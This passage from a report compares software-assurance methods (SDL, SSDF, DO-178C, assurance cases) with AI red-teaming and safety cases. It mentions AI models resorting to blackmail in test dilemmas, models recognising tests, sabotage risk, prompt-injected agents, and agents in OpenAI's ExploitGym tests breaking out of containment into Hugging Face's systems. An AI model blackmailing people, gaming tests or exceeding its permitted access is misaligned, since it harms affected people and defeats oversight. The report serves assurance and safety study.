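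The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to misbehave in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples that also explained the ethical reasons for declining reduced it to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

Training on cases like the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test itself, but didn't reduce it in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Anthropic had used the same kind of training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations unlike its training, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received broader training. The narrow training had made the test less useful for detecting the underlying problem.

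Broader training worked better. In one dataset, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma, and the AI gave advice. Training on it matched the best result on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did best overall in the audit. In another experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave and why.

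Kutasov and colleagues think the broader material works because it teaches reasons as well as actions, but they don't fully understand the effect. They ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and a score of zero on their tests would not rule out misbehaviour elsewhere. They still think direct training makes sense for a narrow fault, such as one particular jailbreak. In the pharmacy's case, direct training may be enough to fix the confusion between two units, but the general habit of answering without enough information needs broader training.

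### Held-out tests

To tell a general improvement from a narrow one, a team needs held-out tests, which are cases that nobody uses to build or adjust the repair. Suppose the pharmacy has 400 questions about children's doses. It gives 200 to the engineers, and the chief pharmacist keeps the other 200. After the repair, the failure rate falls from 20% to 2% on the engineers' questions but only from 20% to 12% on the others, so less than half of the improvement carries over to questions the engineers haven't seen.

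If both halves came from the same template, even a good result on the second half proves little. The chief pharmacist should also hold back a whole category, such as medicines measured in teaspoons. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI warn in *GPT-Red* (2026) that models "quickly overfit" to limited collections of known attacks. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of prompt injections from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each main area of use, and all of agentic coding. On these held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

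GPT-Red had helped train the model it was testing, so the researchers also used a collection of attacks written by people as a more independent check.

Wallace and colleagues also come closer than Microsoft to isolating the value of repetition. They trained a smaller model against fixed attackers and against attackers that kept learning as the model improved. On held-out tests, the model that faced the learning attackers improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This supports running new attacks after each repair, although the experiment covered one kind of prompt injection and involved two AI models training against each other, without a human red team or product team.

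Held-out questions are no longer held out once the pharmacy's engineers have seen which ones failed and changed the assistant in response. The engineers can add those questions to the regression suite, and the chief pharmacist has to write new held-out questions.

### When to stop looking

Red teams can always try another attack, so they need some way to judge whether the search is still worthwhile. Suppose the pharmacy's testers have made 300 successful attacks and sorted them by type. Twelve are of types they have seen only once. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new type:

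chance of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / successful attacks = 12 / 300 = 4%

This works because if we removed one of the 300 attacks at random, there would be a 12 in 300 chance that its type did not appear among the other 299. If the next attack comes from the same source as the others, its type should be new about as often. The method grew out of I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on German ciphers in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes.

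At 4%, the testers would need about 25 more successful attacks, on average, to find a new type. That effort is easy to justify for dangerous doses but not for wrong opening hours. The estimate doesn't indicate how harmful the next type will be. It also depends on how the team sorts its attacks, because finer categories produce more types that appear only once.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the same idea to conventional software testing, which he compares to ecologists estimating the number of species in a rainforest from a limited sample. He tested six programs for more than eight months in total, using a tool that chooses new inputs based on earlier results. Choosing inputs this way breaks the assumption that each attempt is an independent draw from the same source, but the estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved with more testing. But the tool could make far more attempts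 than a human red team, and people may change their approach more abruptly.

A repair also changes the source, so the pharmacy has to start a new count after each one. The estimate applies only to the testers who produced the sample. If they all rely on a few favourite methods, they will soon stop finding new types, and the estimate will approach zero even if other methods would work. The chain could check this by bringing in several parents who have not seen the earlier results. If their first 50 successful attacks included five new types, the 4% would have reflected the first team's habits more than the assistant's remaining faults.

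## How other software assurance models work

Engineers had ways to justify trust in software long before chatbots. Some rely on careful development, in which trained programmers model threats and review one another's code. Standards in aviation and the process industries require more evidence as the possible harm grows. Other developers write an argument that their system is safe and have someone else challenge it. The pharmacy chain's table of maximum doses is ordinary software and could satisfy all of these methods, but the assistant it protects could satisfy only parts of each.

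### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

In January 2002, Bill Gates emailed Microsoft's staff to demand more secure and reliable products. According to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, the company first acted on this in Windows Server 2003, and its leaders approved the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) about two years after the email. eWEEK reported that by 2005 the SDL was mandatory for about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped.

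*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes a process that begins when a central security team assigns the product team an adviser, called the "security buddy". During design, the product team models threats and lists the parts of the program that an outsider can reach. Programmers then follow coding standards, scan the code with tools that recognise common errors, review it by hand, and "fuzz" the program by feeding it malformed input to see whether it breaks. While customers try a test version, the team reviews and tests everything again, including old code it hasn't touched. After the release, the team handles reported flaws and looks for the mistake behind each one.

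The Final Security Review takes place two to six months before the software is complete. The central security team interviews the product team and checks whether newly reported attacks on similar software would work. It also re-examines bugs that were first classified as security problems and later dismissed. If the product is a major one, the security team tries to break into it. If the reviewers find a pattern of flaws, the product team must fix both the flaws and the stage that let them through, perhaps with better training or tools.

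Lipner and Howard don't think attacking a nearly finished product is a good way to make it secure. If the final attack turns up many flaws, they take that as a sign that the earlier stages failed. An AI team depends much more on such attacks. The pharmacy's engineers can't scan the model for the line of code that confuses pounds with kilograms, because no such line exists, so red-teaming has to find many of the flaws that scanning tools and code review would find in the SDL.

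The SDL also depends on repairs lasting. Once a programmer corrects a line of code, it stays correct until somebody changes it or something it depends on. But the pharmacy's instruction to confirm the unit of weight could stop working after the provider updates the model, even if nobody at the chain changes the instruction. The second look at dismissed bugs would be easy to adapt, though. A pharmacist from outside the team could reread a sample of the conversations the team had marked as false alarms.

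Microsoft's 2026 version of the SDL adds guidance in six areas: threat modelling for AI, observability (recording enough to see what a system is doing), protecting stored memory, controlling the identity and permissions of agents, publishing models, and shutting systems down safely. When an agent has its own identity, investigators can tell from the logs whether the agent or its user opened a file. Microsoft also wants security requirements that teams can adapt to their own systems, since AI is too flexible for a fixed checklist. That seems right, but reviewers will find it harder to judge whether a team has met such requirements.

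### Counting vulnerabilities

The evidence that the SDL worked consists mostly of counts of security bulletins, the notices Microsoft publishes when it fixes a flaw. Lipner and Howard counted the serious bulletins in the year after the release of Windows 2000, which predated the SDL, and of Windows Server 2003, which used most of it. For the database SQL Server and the mail server Exchange, they compared equal periods before and after an update that followed a concentrated round of security work, using 24 months for SQL Server and 18 for Exchange. The later versions had fewer bulletins. In two years, the web server in Windows Server 2003 had one bulletin, for a component that isn't installed by default.

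Lipner and Howard call conclusive claims "premature" and their samples small, although they end by saying that Microsoft's experience indicates the SDL is effective. The number of bulletins for SQL Server might have fallen without any extra work, because outsiders tend to find the easy flaws first. The counts also depend on how hard people look. *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE*, a 2006 analysis of a public list of software flaws, found the data inconclusive on whether overall software security was improving, and suggested that differences between suppliers might partly reflect how people research and disclose flaws.

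The argument continued for years. Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Security Development Life Cycle (SDL) Metrics* (2008) accepted that Microsoft's software had improved a lot but wanted better measurements than public counts. A Microsoft article about Windows Vista conceded that the counts were debatable but called them "the only concrete metric we have". The counts are moderate evidence in the SDL's favour, but the company that invented the SDL gathered them. Judging an AI lifecycle by its number of reported incidents would raise the same difficulty.

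### A shared baseline for secure development

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) collects the practices of methods like the SDL into one list that any company can use. Its four groups of practices are preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering and theft, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft of the next edition, adds one practice for improving the process over time and another for making updates robust and reliable.

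NIST's supplement for generative AI, SP 800-218A, is *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). It recommends that developers guard a model's weights (its numerical parameters) as carefully as source code, check training data for signs of tampering, and retest a model whenever they retrain it or add new sources of data. It also recommends that they decide in advance when they would stop using a model or return to an earlier version, and consider how they would carry on without it. The pharmacy could prepare to work without its model by keeping enough pharmacists on call to answer dosing questions.

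Under the SSDF, a company should know where every part of its software came from. Developers can track the code that defines a model's structure, but the weights exist only after training, and Booth and colleagues accept that nobody can fully trace how the data and the training produced them. They advise companies to document which parts their secure practices don't cover. Any AI team could keep such a list, and the pharmacy's would start with the provider's training data.

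The supplement covers only cybersecurity and leaves out deployment and operation. An assistant could therefore meet every recommendation and still tell a parent to give a child twice the right dose of a medicine.

Until January 2026, companies that sold software to the US government had to attest that they followed selected SSDF practices. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then withdrew the rule. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) calls the process "unproven and burdensome" and lets each agency set its own requirements, with the SSDF as one option. Steve Lipner, who co-wrote the 2005 paper on the SDL and now runs the industry group SAFECode, replied in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that a company with a mature security programme could attest without much trouble, and that a single baseline spared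 agencies from using scarce experts to write their own. If every agency writes a different form, suppliers will spend time on paperwork that they could have spent on security.

Lipner's point about duplicated forms is convincing. But the attestation was only a supplier's statement about its own practices, and neither side offers a measurement of whether it made software safer.

### Maturity models

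Maturity models grade an organisation rather than a product. The Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), from the non-profit foundation OWASP, is a prescriptive model that divides software security into 15 practices and describes three levels of maturity for each. In threat modelling, for example, a company at the first level models threats to its riskiest applications on a best-effort basis, one at the second uses a standard method and trains people in it, and one at the third keeps reviewing and improving the method. A company scores itself, chooses a target for each practice, and plans how to reach it.

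The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) describes what companies do about software security. Its researchers began by asking nine companies in 2008, and later editions have covered more than a hundred. A company can compare its own activities with those of the others. If most banks in the survey run a certain test and yours doesn't, you may want to know why. But a common activity isn't necessarily useful, and SAMM's advice can likewise be sensible but untested.

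Both models are based on the assumption that organisations with good practices produce good software. That assumption is weaker for generative AI, because a company with excellent practices may rent an AI model from another company whose practices it can't inspect. Even so, a survey like BSIMM would be valuable in AI, where outsiders know little about what companies ordinarily do. It could report how many companies rerun their tests after a provider's update, or how many have ever blocked a release.

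### From a hazard to a test

Safety certification starts from the harm a system must prevent. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, engineers estimate how often a hazard would occur without protection and decide how often an accident would be tolerable. Suppose a chemical reactor would overheat once in ten years without protection, and the operator can tolerate one accident in 50,000 years. The automatic shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. The standard assigns this failure rate a safety integrity level (SIL) of 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, and recommends stricter design and testing methods at each higher level.

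The pharmacy chain could do the same arithmetic for its table of maximum doses. Without the table, the assistant gives 46 unsafe answers a day, and the chain tolerates two. If all 46 exceed a limit in the table, the check against it can miss at most one in 23, a target within the standard's lowest level. A simple program could meet that target, so the chain would have turned part of a hard problem about a language model into an easy one about ordinary software.

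In aviation, the equivalent standard for software is DO-178C. Compliance with an earlier edition had been the main route to approval for commercial aircraft for about two decades, according to Holloway's *Explicate '78* (2015), and regulators recognised the current edition in 2013. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* describes the guidance as a set of objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence. Engineers first work out the worst effect a failure could have. That effect determines the software's level, from A to E, according to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017). In the US, the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells applicants to satisfy every objective for the level and produce the records that demonstrate it.

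| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | The requirements |
| E | None | 0 | No testing needed |

Each level includes all the tests from the levels below it. Suppose the pharmacy's software contains the rule "block the answer if the dose is above the maximum or the child is under two". To run every statement, a tester needs only one case that the rule blocks. Level B also requires a case that the rule lets through. Level A requires three cases: a safe dose for an older child, an excessive dose for an older child, and a safe dose for a baby. If a programmer typed "and" instead of "or", the level A tests would expose the mistake,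 but a level B tester who tried an excessive dose for a baby and a safe dose for an older child would see the right result both times.

Engineers also have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so that an inspector can find the requirement behind any line of code. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains that the traces and the coverage results together show that all the software's functions come from requirements and that no dead code remains.

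This method fails at almost every step when applied to a language model. Nobody has a complete set of requirements for the model's answers, and no single parameter corresponds to any requirement. Code coverage is also uninformative because a model performs nearly the same arithmetic for every question. A single question could run almost every line of the software and provide very little evidence about the next answer.

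Aviation manufacturers want to use machine learning for tasks such as seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path, according to *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025). SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) assessed whether existing standards were compatible with machine learning and set out what a new one would need. In August 2025, the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing that standard hoped to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December. The committee has been working since 2019, although these aviation uses are much narrower than a pharmacy assistant's.

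### Why testing can't prove extremely low failure rates

Standards like DO-178C rely heavily on how engineers built the software because nobody can test it for long enough to show that it meets the safety target. For civil aircraft, that target is usually less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this target for one critical system would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

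In 1993, two NASA researchers worked out how long a test would take. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If its failure rate is constant, the average time to a failure is

10 hours / −ln(1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>10</sup> hours

Testing several copies at once divides the wait by the number of copies:

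| Copies under test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure is also too few for a reliable estimate, so a proper test would take longer still.

Testers normally repair the faults they find, and "reliability growth" models use the improvement so far to estimate how reliable the program has become. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

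*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and as they remove them, the program fails less often, so the remaining faults take longer to find. In one military command system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, so gaining confidence in the repaired program through testing requires running it for a long time again.

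They also calculate what a tester can conclude from a perfect record. For somebody who knows nothing else about a program that has run for a time *T* without failing,

chance of surviving a further time *t* = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

The chance of running for another period as long as the first without a failure is therefore one half. If the pharmacists read 30,000 conversations without finding a failure, they have just enough evidence, by the rule of three, to support the chain's limit of one in 10,000. But the same formula gives an even chance of an unsafe answer within the next 30,000 conversations, which is a day and a half of traffic.

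Better odds require other reasons for confidence. An engineer can load a bridge well beyond its normal traffic and infer that it is safe for ordinary cars, because a structure that carries a heavy load will carry a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of events, which may look unremarkable. Language models have this problem too, so an assistant that handles a difficult question about kidney disease may still get a simple one about paracetamol wrong.

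Faster computers have removed part of the obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that engineers can now simulate very long tests, but they then have to worry about whether the test equipment and the test oracle are correct. Generative AI has the same problem. The chain could run a billion simulated conversations overnight if it paid for enough computers, but its grader wrongly flags 3% of safe answers, so the pharmacists would get about 30 million false alarms.

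The pharmacy's limit is modest enough to test, but much larger services are closer to the aviation problem. People ask Microsoft's products more than 50 million health questions a day. At that volume, even a rate of one dangerous answer in a billion would produce one every 20 days.

### What a good development record proves

If testing can't establish such rates, perhaps a trustworthy method can. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how far this goes. If a method has succeeded on all *n* projects so far and nobody has other reasons to trust it, the expected chance of success next time is

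(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After ten successes out of ten, the estimated chance of another success is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next project falls short. This estimate is generous because it relies on the new project being just like the old ones, which an AI company could hardly assume after moving from question-answering systems to agents.

It is unclear how well DO-178C and IEC 61508 work. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway write that software in industries such as aviation has a good safety record, but that little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what working would mean. Trained pilots, backup systems and thorough accident investigations may also contribute to aviation's record. Littlewood and Strigini, in their 2011 article, call it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagree about how reliable a system must be if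 its engineers followed the practices for a given safety integrity level (SIL).

Engineers have drawn opposite lessons from all this. Some think that assigning failure probabilities to software dangerously tempts people to delude themselves. Others have cited Littlewood and Strigini to defend certification without such figures, arguing that nobody could produce them anyway. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions. They want developers to state a claim together with their confidence in it, and to admit when the evidence is too weak, so that society can decide whether to accept the risk. They also deny having set a universal limit on what testing can prove, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. Strigini (2025) still makes much the same case, while acknowledging that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe.

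Another approach is to require less reliability from the software itself. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* starts from the problem that avionics needs more reliability than tests can establish. A software failure causes an accident only if everything around the software fails to stop it. A pharmacy chain that can't prove its assistant will never suggest ten times the right dose can still make sure a separate program blocks that answer.

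### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns safety. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require a safety case for every offshore installation. The operator has to explain why its own platform is safe instead of completing a regulator's checklist.

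Holloway argues that DO-178C also contains an assurance case, but an implicit one, because the standard lists what engineers must do without explaining why that should make the software safe. John Rushby of SRI, a research institute in California, notes that an explicit case can in principle fit a particular system more closely and adapt faster to new techniques. That should suit generative AI, where techniques change every few months.

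The pharmacy's top claim might be that the assistant is acceptably safe for answering customers' questions about doses. The chain would support it with smaller claims, each with its own evidence, and record what could defeat each one:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| At most one answer in 10,000 is unsafe | Pharmacists read 30,000 conversations and found no failures | The provider has changed the model since |
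| The table blocks every dose above the maximum | Tests traced to each entry in the table | The assistant recorded the child's weight in the wrong unit |
| The chain would notice within an hour if the table stopped working | An hourly test conversation with an absurd dose | Nobody receives the alarm |

The argument connects the evidence to the decision. A reviewer who read only the test results for the table could be satisfied with them, but the second row shows that the table is only as good as the weight it receives. The last column is also useful after release. If the provider announces a new model, a reviewer can see at once from the chain which claim has lost its support and which two still stand.

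Safety cases have a serious weakness, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has pointed out for years. People who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and they tend to find it. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that a system is dangerous. An AI team could do both by writing a safety case and then asking its red team to find a counterexample to every claim.

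### AMLAS and machine learning

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the best-known method for assuring machine learning. It has six stages: setting the scope, deriving safety requirements for the learned component, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. At each stage, developers produce evidence and fit it into a ready-made argument pattern. If they can't support a claim, they go back to an earlier stage.

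For a car that has to recognise pedestrians, engineers start from the whole vehicle and work out how early it must detect a person to stop in time. They turn this into a requirement for the model, such as detecting nearly all pedestrians within a certain distance. Then they argue that the training data includes enough people at night, in the rain and in wheelchairs, and that separate test data supports the same conclusion.

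AMLAS therefore traces a set of data instead of a line of code, which works when the developer controls the data and the model has one task. The pharmacy chain meets neither condition. Its provider owns the training data, so the chain can't make any argument about it, and "give good advice about medicines" is much harder to turn into a measurable requirement than "detect a pedestrian at 50 metres". The chain could still use the first two stages for a narrow part of the problem. Starting from the injury to a child, the team could derive a requirement that the assistant never gives a dose by weight before confirming the unit, and then look for test questions that cover every unit parents use.

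### Safety cases for frontier AI

Since 2024, researchers and some companies have applied the same idea to the most capable models, where the feared outcome is a catastrophe that nobody has observed. The case therefore can't rest on a failure rate and needs other arguments, which Joshua Clymer and three co-authors sorted into four kinds in 2024. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, that it can be trusted not to try, or, for much stronger systems, that other trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe.

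The inability argument is the simplest, but it weakens as models improve and depends on tests that draw out a model's full ability. The argument from trust is harder to make because some models can recognise tests. Safeguards are easier to examine because testers can attack them directly, but this testing has all the limits of red-teaming.

Companies now use documents of this kind. Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for a safety case review before external release once a model reaches certain dangerous capability levels. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misuse of their access in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. METR reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. Anthropic has since written similar reports on newer models. METR's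 review partly answers Leveson's criticism, but the developer still chooses what to argue and supplies most of the evidence.

A written case might have helped OpenAI in its ExploitGym tests. If it had listed in advance that messages between agents and forbidden internet access would invalidate the claim of containment, the team that saw both in late May would have had a written reason to stop the tests six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

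## Which risks each approach covers

The pharmacy chain could follow any of these methods carefully and still miss a serious risk, because each one addresses particular harms. A team using a secure development method would look for tampering with the leaflet library but might never check whether parents had stopped reading the packet.

The table below compares four approaches on fifteen risks. The first twelve are the risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile. The last three, which concern agents, human control and internal testing, are included to check whether that list omits important risks.

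"Required" means that at least one of the approach's documents names the risk and includes actions against it, even if following the document is voluntary. "Possible" means that a team could use the method on at least part of the risk. "Absent" means that the risk is outside the method's scope. These labels are based on an interpretation of the texts and do not show what companies do.

The brackets name the document behind each mark:

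- "NIST" is the Generative AI Profile. The number is how many of its 212 suggested actions carry that risk's label, and many actions carry several labels.
- "NIST, NSA and CISA" is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written by NIST and two US security agencies.
- "EU Code" is the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice.
- "RAND" is RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from a US research organisation.
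- "SSDF" is NIST's secure development supplement for generative AI, and "SDL" is Microsoft's 2026 version of its own method.
- "Cyber AI Profile" is a draft NIST guide to AI and cybersecurity.
- IEC 61508 and DO-178C are the industrial and aviation safety standards.

One international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, supports the whole last column. It sets out the structure of an assurance case, but the writer chooses what to argue for.

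| Risk | Generative AI loop | Secure development | Safety certification | Assurance case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons information: easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Required (NIST, 31) | Possible (RAND) | Absent (IEC 61508) | Possible |
| Confabulation: confident but false content | Required (NIST, 18) | Possible (RAND) | Possible (IEC 61508) | Possible |
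| Dangerous, violent or hateful content: such as threats or encouragement of self-harm | Required (NIST, 31) | Possible (RAND) | Absent (IEC 61508) | Possible |
| Data privacy: leaks or misuse of personal data | Required (NIST, 29) | Required (RAND) | Absent (IEC 61508) | Possible |
| Environmental impacts: damage from the computing that models need | Required (NIST, 4) | Absent (RAND) | Absent (IEC 61508) | Possible |
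| Harmful bias or homogenisation: unfair differences between groups, or outputs that are too alike | Required (NIST, over 50) | Possible (SSDF) | Absent (IEC 61508) | Possible |
| Human-AI configuration: over-reliance, needless distrust or emotional entanglement | Required (NIST, 58) | Absent (RAND) | Possible (IEC 61508) | Possible |
| Information integrity: the spread of false or misleading material | Required (NIST, 73) | Possible (RAND) | Absent (IEC 61508) | Possible |
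| Information security: help for hackers, and new ways to attack AI systems | Required (NIST, 51) | Required (SSDF) | Possible (IEC 61508) | Possible |
| Intellectual property: copying protected work or exposing trade secrets | Required (NIST, 28) | Possible (RAND) | Absent (IEC 61508) | Possible |
| Obscene or abusive content: including sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent | Required (NIST, 14) | Possible (RAND) | Absent (IEC 61508) | Possible |
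| Value chain: outside components that nobody has properly checked | Required (NIST, 36) | Required (RAND) | Required (DO-178C) | Possible |
| Agents acting beyond their authority | Required (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Required (SDL) | Possible (DO-178C) | Possible |
| Loss of human control: people can no longer correct or stop a system | Required (EU Code) | Possible (Cyber AI Profile) | Possible (IEC 61508) | Possible |
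| Harm during internal testing or use | Required (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Possible (RAND) | Absent (DO-178C) | Possible |

### Breadth and depth in the AI loop

The generative AI column is full partly because twelve of the rows come from a document written for that approach. The action counts are more informative. NIST attaches 73 actions to information integrity and only four to environmental impacts, all four under "measure". A company could use those four to learn how much electricity and water its model uses, but none of them involves reducing that use.

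The number of actions for each risk measures attention rather than protection. Bias has more than 50 actions and human-AI configuration has 58, while obscene content has 14 and confabulation 18, even though the loop might be expected to do best on harmful content and worst on slow social effects. Many of the actions on information integrity concern provenance, which was one of the working group's four topics. One of the 14 actions on obscene content is to set up mechanisms that stop a system from generating sexual images of children, which probably prevents more harm than several surveys of users.

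Slow effects are also much harder to measure. NIST suggests user studies and impact assessments, but accepts that current methods make it difficult to precisely estimate long-term or society-wide effects. The pharmacists can count unsafe doses in a week of conversations. Finding out whether parents have stopped reading leaflets could take years, and the chain would still have to separate the effect of its assistant from that of other chatbots. Poor measurement, rather than neglect, therefore makes the loop weaker on social effects.

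A clearer gap is harm that adds up across many systems. Suppose fifty pharmacy chains each run an assistant that gives two unsafe answers a day. Each chain is within its own limit, but together they give 100 unsafe answers a day. If all fifty rent the same model, one bad update could raise every chain's failure rate at once. NIST calls this dependence on one model an "algorithmic monoculture" and warns that it can make failures happen together. It suggests that a company might create a special risk level for the problem, but that would do little for a chain that can't see the other 49 chains' results. The model's provider or a regulator would be better placed to add them up.

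### Agents, human control and internal tests

NIST limited its 2024 profile to risks that already had evidence behind them, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That kept the list practical, but the field moved quickly. The profile lists autonomous agents among the security threats to assess, and recommends that companies be able to deactivate a system and decide in advance what would justify doing so. It also suggests assessing the health of workers who see violent or sexual material while training a model. None of its actions specifically addresses a test that breaks into another company's systems.

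The marks in the last three rows therefore depend on other documents. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits or safeguards for human oversight. The definition applies during development, testing and use, even if no outsider is harmed. Their ten voluntary practices include restricting agents' network access, limiting messages between agents to intended channels, and building a way to stop agents quickly. OpenAI's ExploitGym tests had problems in all three areas.

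These practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and the EU chapter is for providers of the largest models. If the pharmacy chain relied on NIST's profile alone, the last three marks in the AI column would drop to "possible".

The agencies also distinguish cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data, from control incidents, which an AI system causes. If an attacker hides an instruction in a leaflet and the pharmacy's agent follows it by emailing customer records to a stranger, that is a cybersecurity incident, because the attacker directed the action. If the agent orders 500 unwanted prescriptions without anyone telling it to, that is a control incident, and a security team looking for an intruder won't find one. Some events are both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's systems on its own.

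The practices draw heavily on cybersecurity guidance, so they could arguably support the second column too. The boundary is also changing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 400 people that covered harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks. NIST still lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work.

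### What security controls leave out

Secure development should cover supplier and tampering risks well, and RAND's comparison supports this. It sorts security controls into fifteen families and marks which families apply during the design, development, deployment and operation of an AI system. Eleven families apply in all four phases, including supply chain security and checks that nobody has altered a model. The comparison doesn't measure how well the controls work.

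The SSDF supplement does not cover harmful output from a system that nobody has compromised, but RAND includes "output monitoring and safety checks" and "evaluation, red-teaming, and safety testing". Without those two families, six risks in the secure development column would be marked "absent" instead of "possible": weapons information, confabulation, dangerous content, information integrity, intellectual property and obscene content.

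The team still has to decide which outputs are unsafe. RAND ranks its controls by how far they might reduce threats listed by OWASP and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, two security groups. A pharmacy that followed the ranking might scan its AI assistant's answers for leaked phone numbers but not check whether the doses are correct.

The same label can also cover opposite concerns. Under intellectual property, NIST is mostly concerned that a model will copy other people's work, while RAND wants to stop thieves from copying the developer's algorithms. Under information security, secure development protects the pharmacy's assistant from hackers but does much less to stop the assistant from helping a hacker attack somebody else.

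NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, published in December 2025, covers both AI as something to protect and AI as a weapon. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes its three focus areas. At the pharmacy, they might work like this:

| Focus area | Purpose | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Protect the AI systems an organisation uses | Give the assistant its own identity and credentials |
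| Defend | Use AI to improve cybersecurity | Have AI search the logs for break-ins |
| Thwart | Resist attackers who use AI | Train staff to recognise a supplier's faked voice |

The draft also suggests defining when to disable an AI system's autonomy, so it is marked under loss of human control. Only the first focus area protects the assistant itself. *Cyber AI Profiles*, by Farmer and Abutouq, describes the document as a preliminary draft with a fuller public draft to follow, so the details may change.

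Other security documents also emphasise attackers. NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI, with a focus on agents, that sorts them partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The pharmacy's confusion between pounds and kilograms involves no attacker, so it can't be classified this way. IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* compares organising safeguards by function, by lifecycle stage and by threat. It criticises the threat-based approach as "exclusively focused on adversarial actors", and the lifecycle approach because it can omit work that cuts across stages.

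Published crosswalks help companies connect these documents. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law compared several AI frameworks under NIST's four functions, and Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches the Generative AI Profile with a catalogue of security controls. A security team can use such a mapping to avoid duplicating work. But crosswalks usually match activities rather than harms, so they may pair two documents that both call for monitoring even if one means monitoring for intruders and the other for bad advice.

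### Certification and assurance cases

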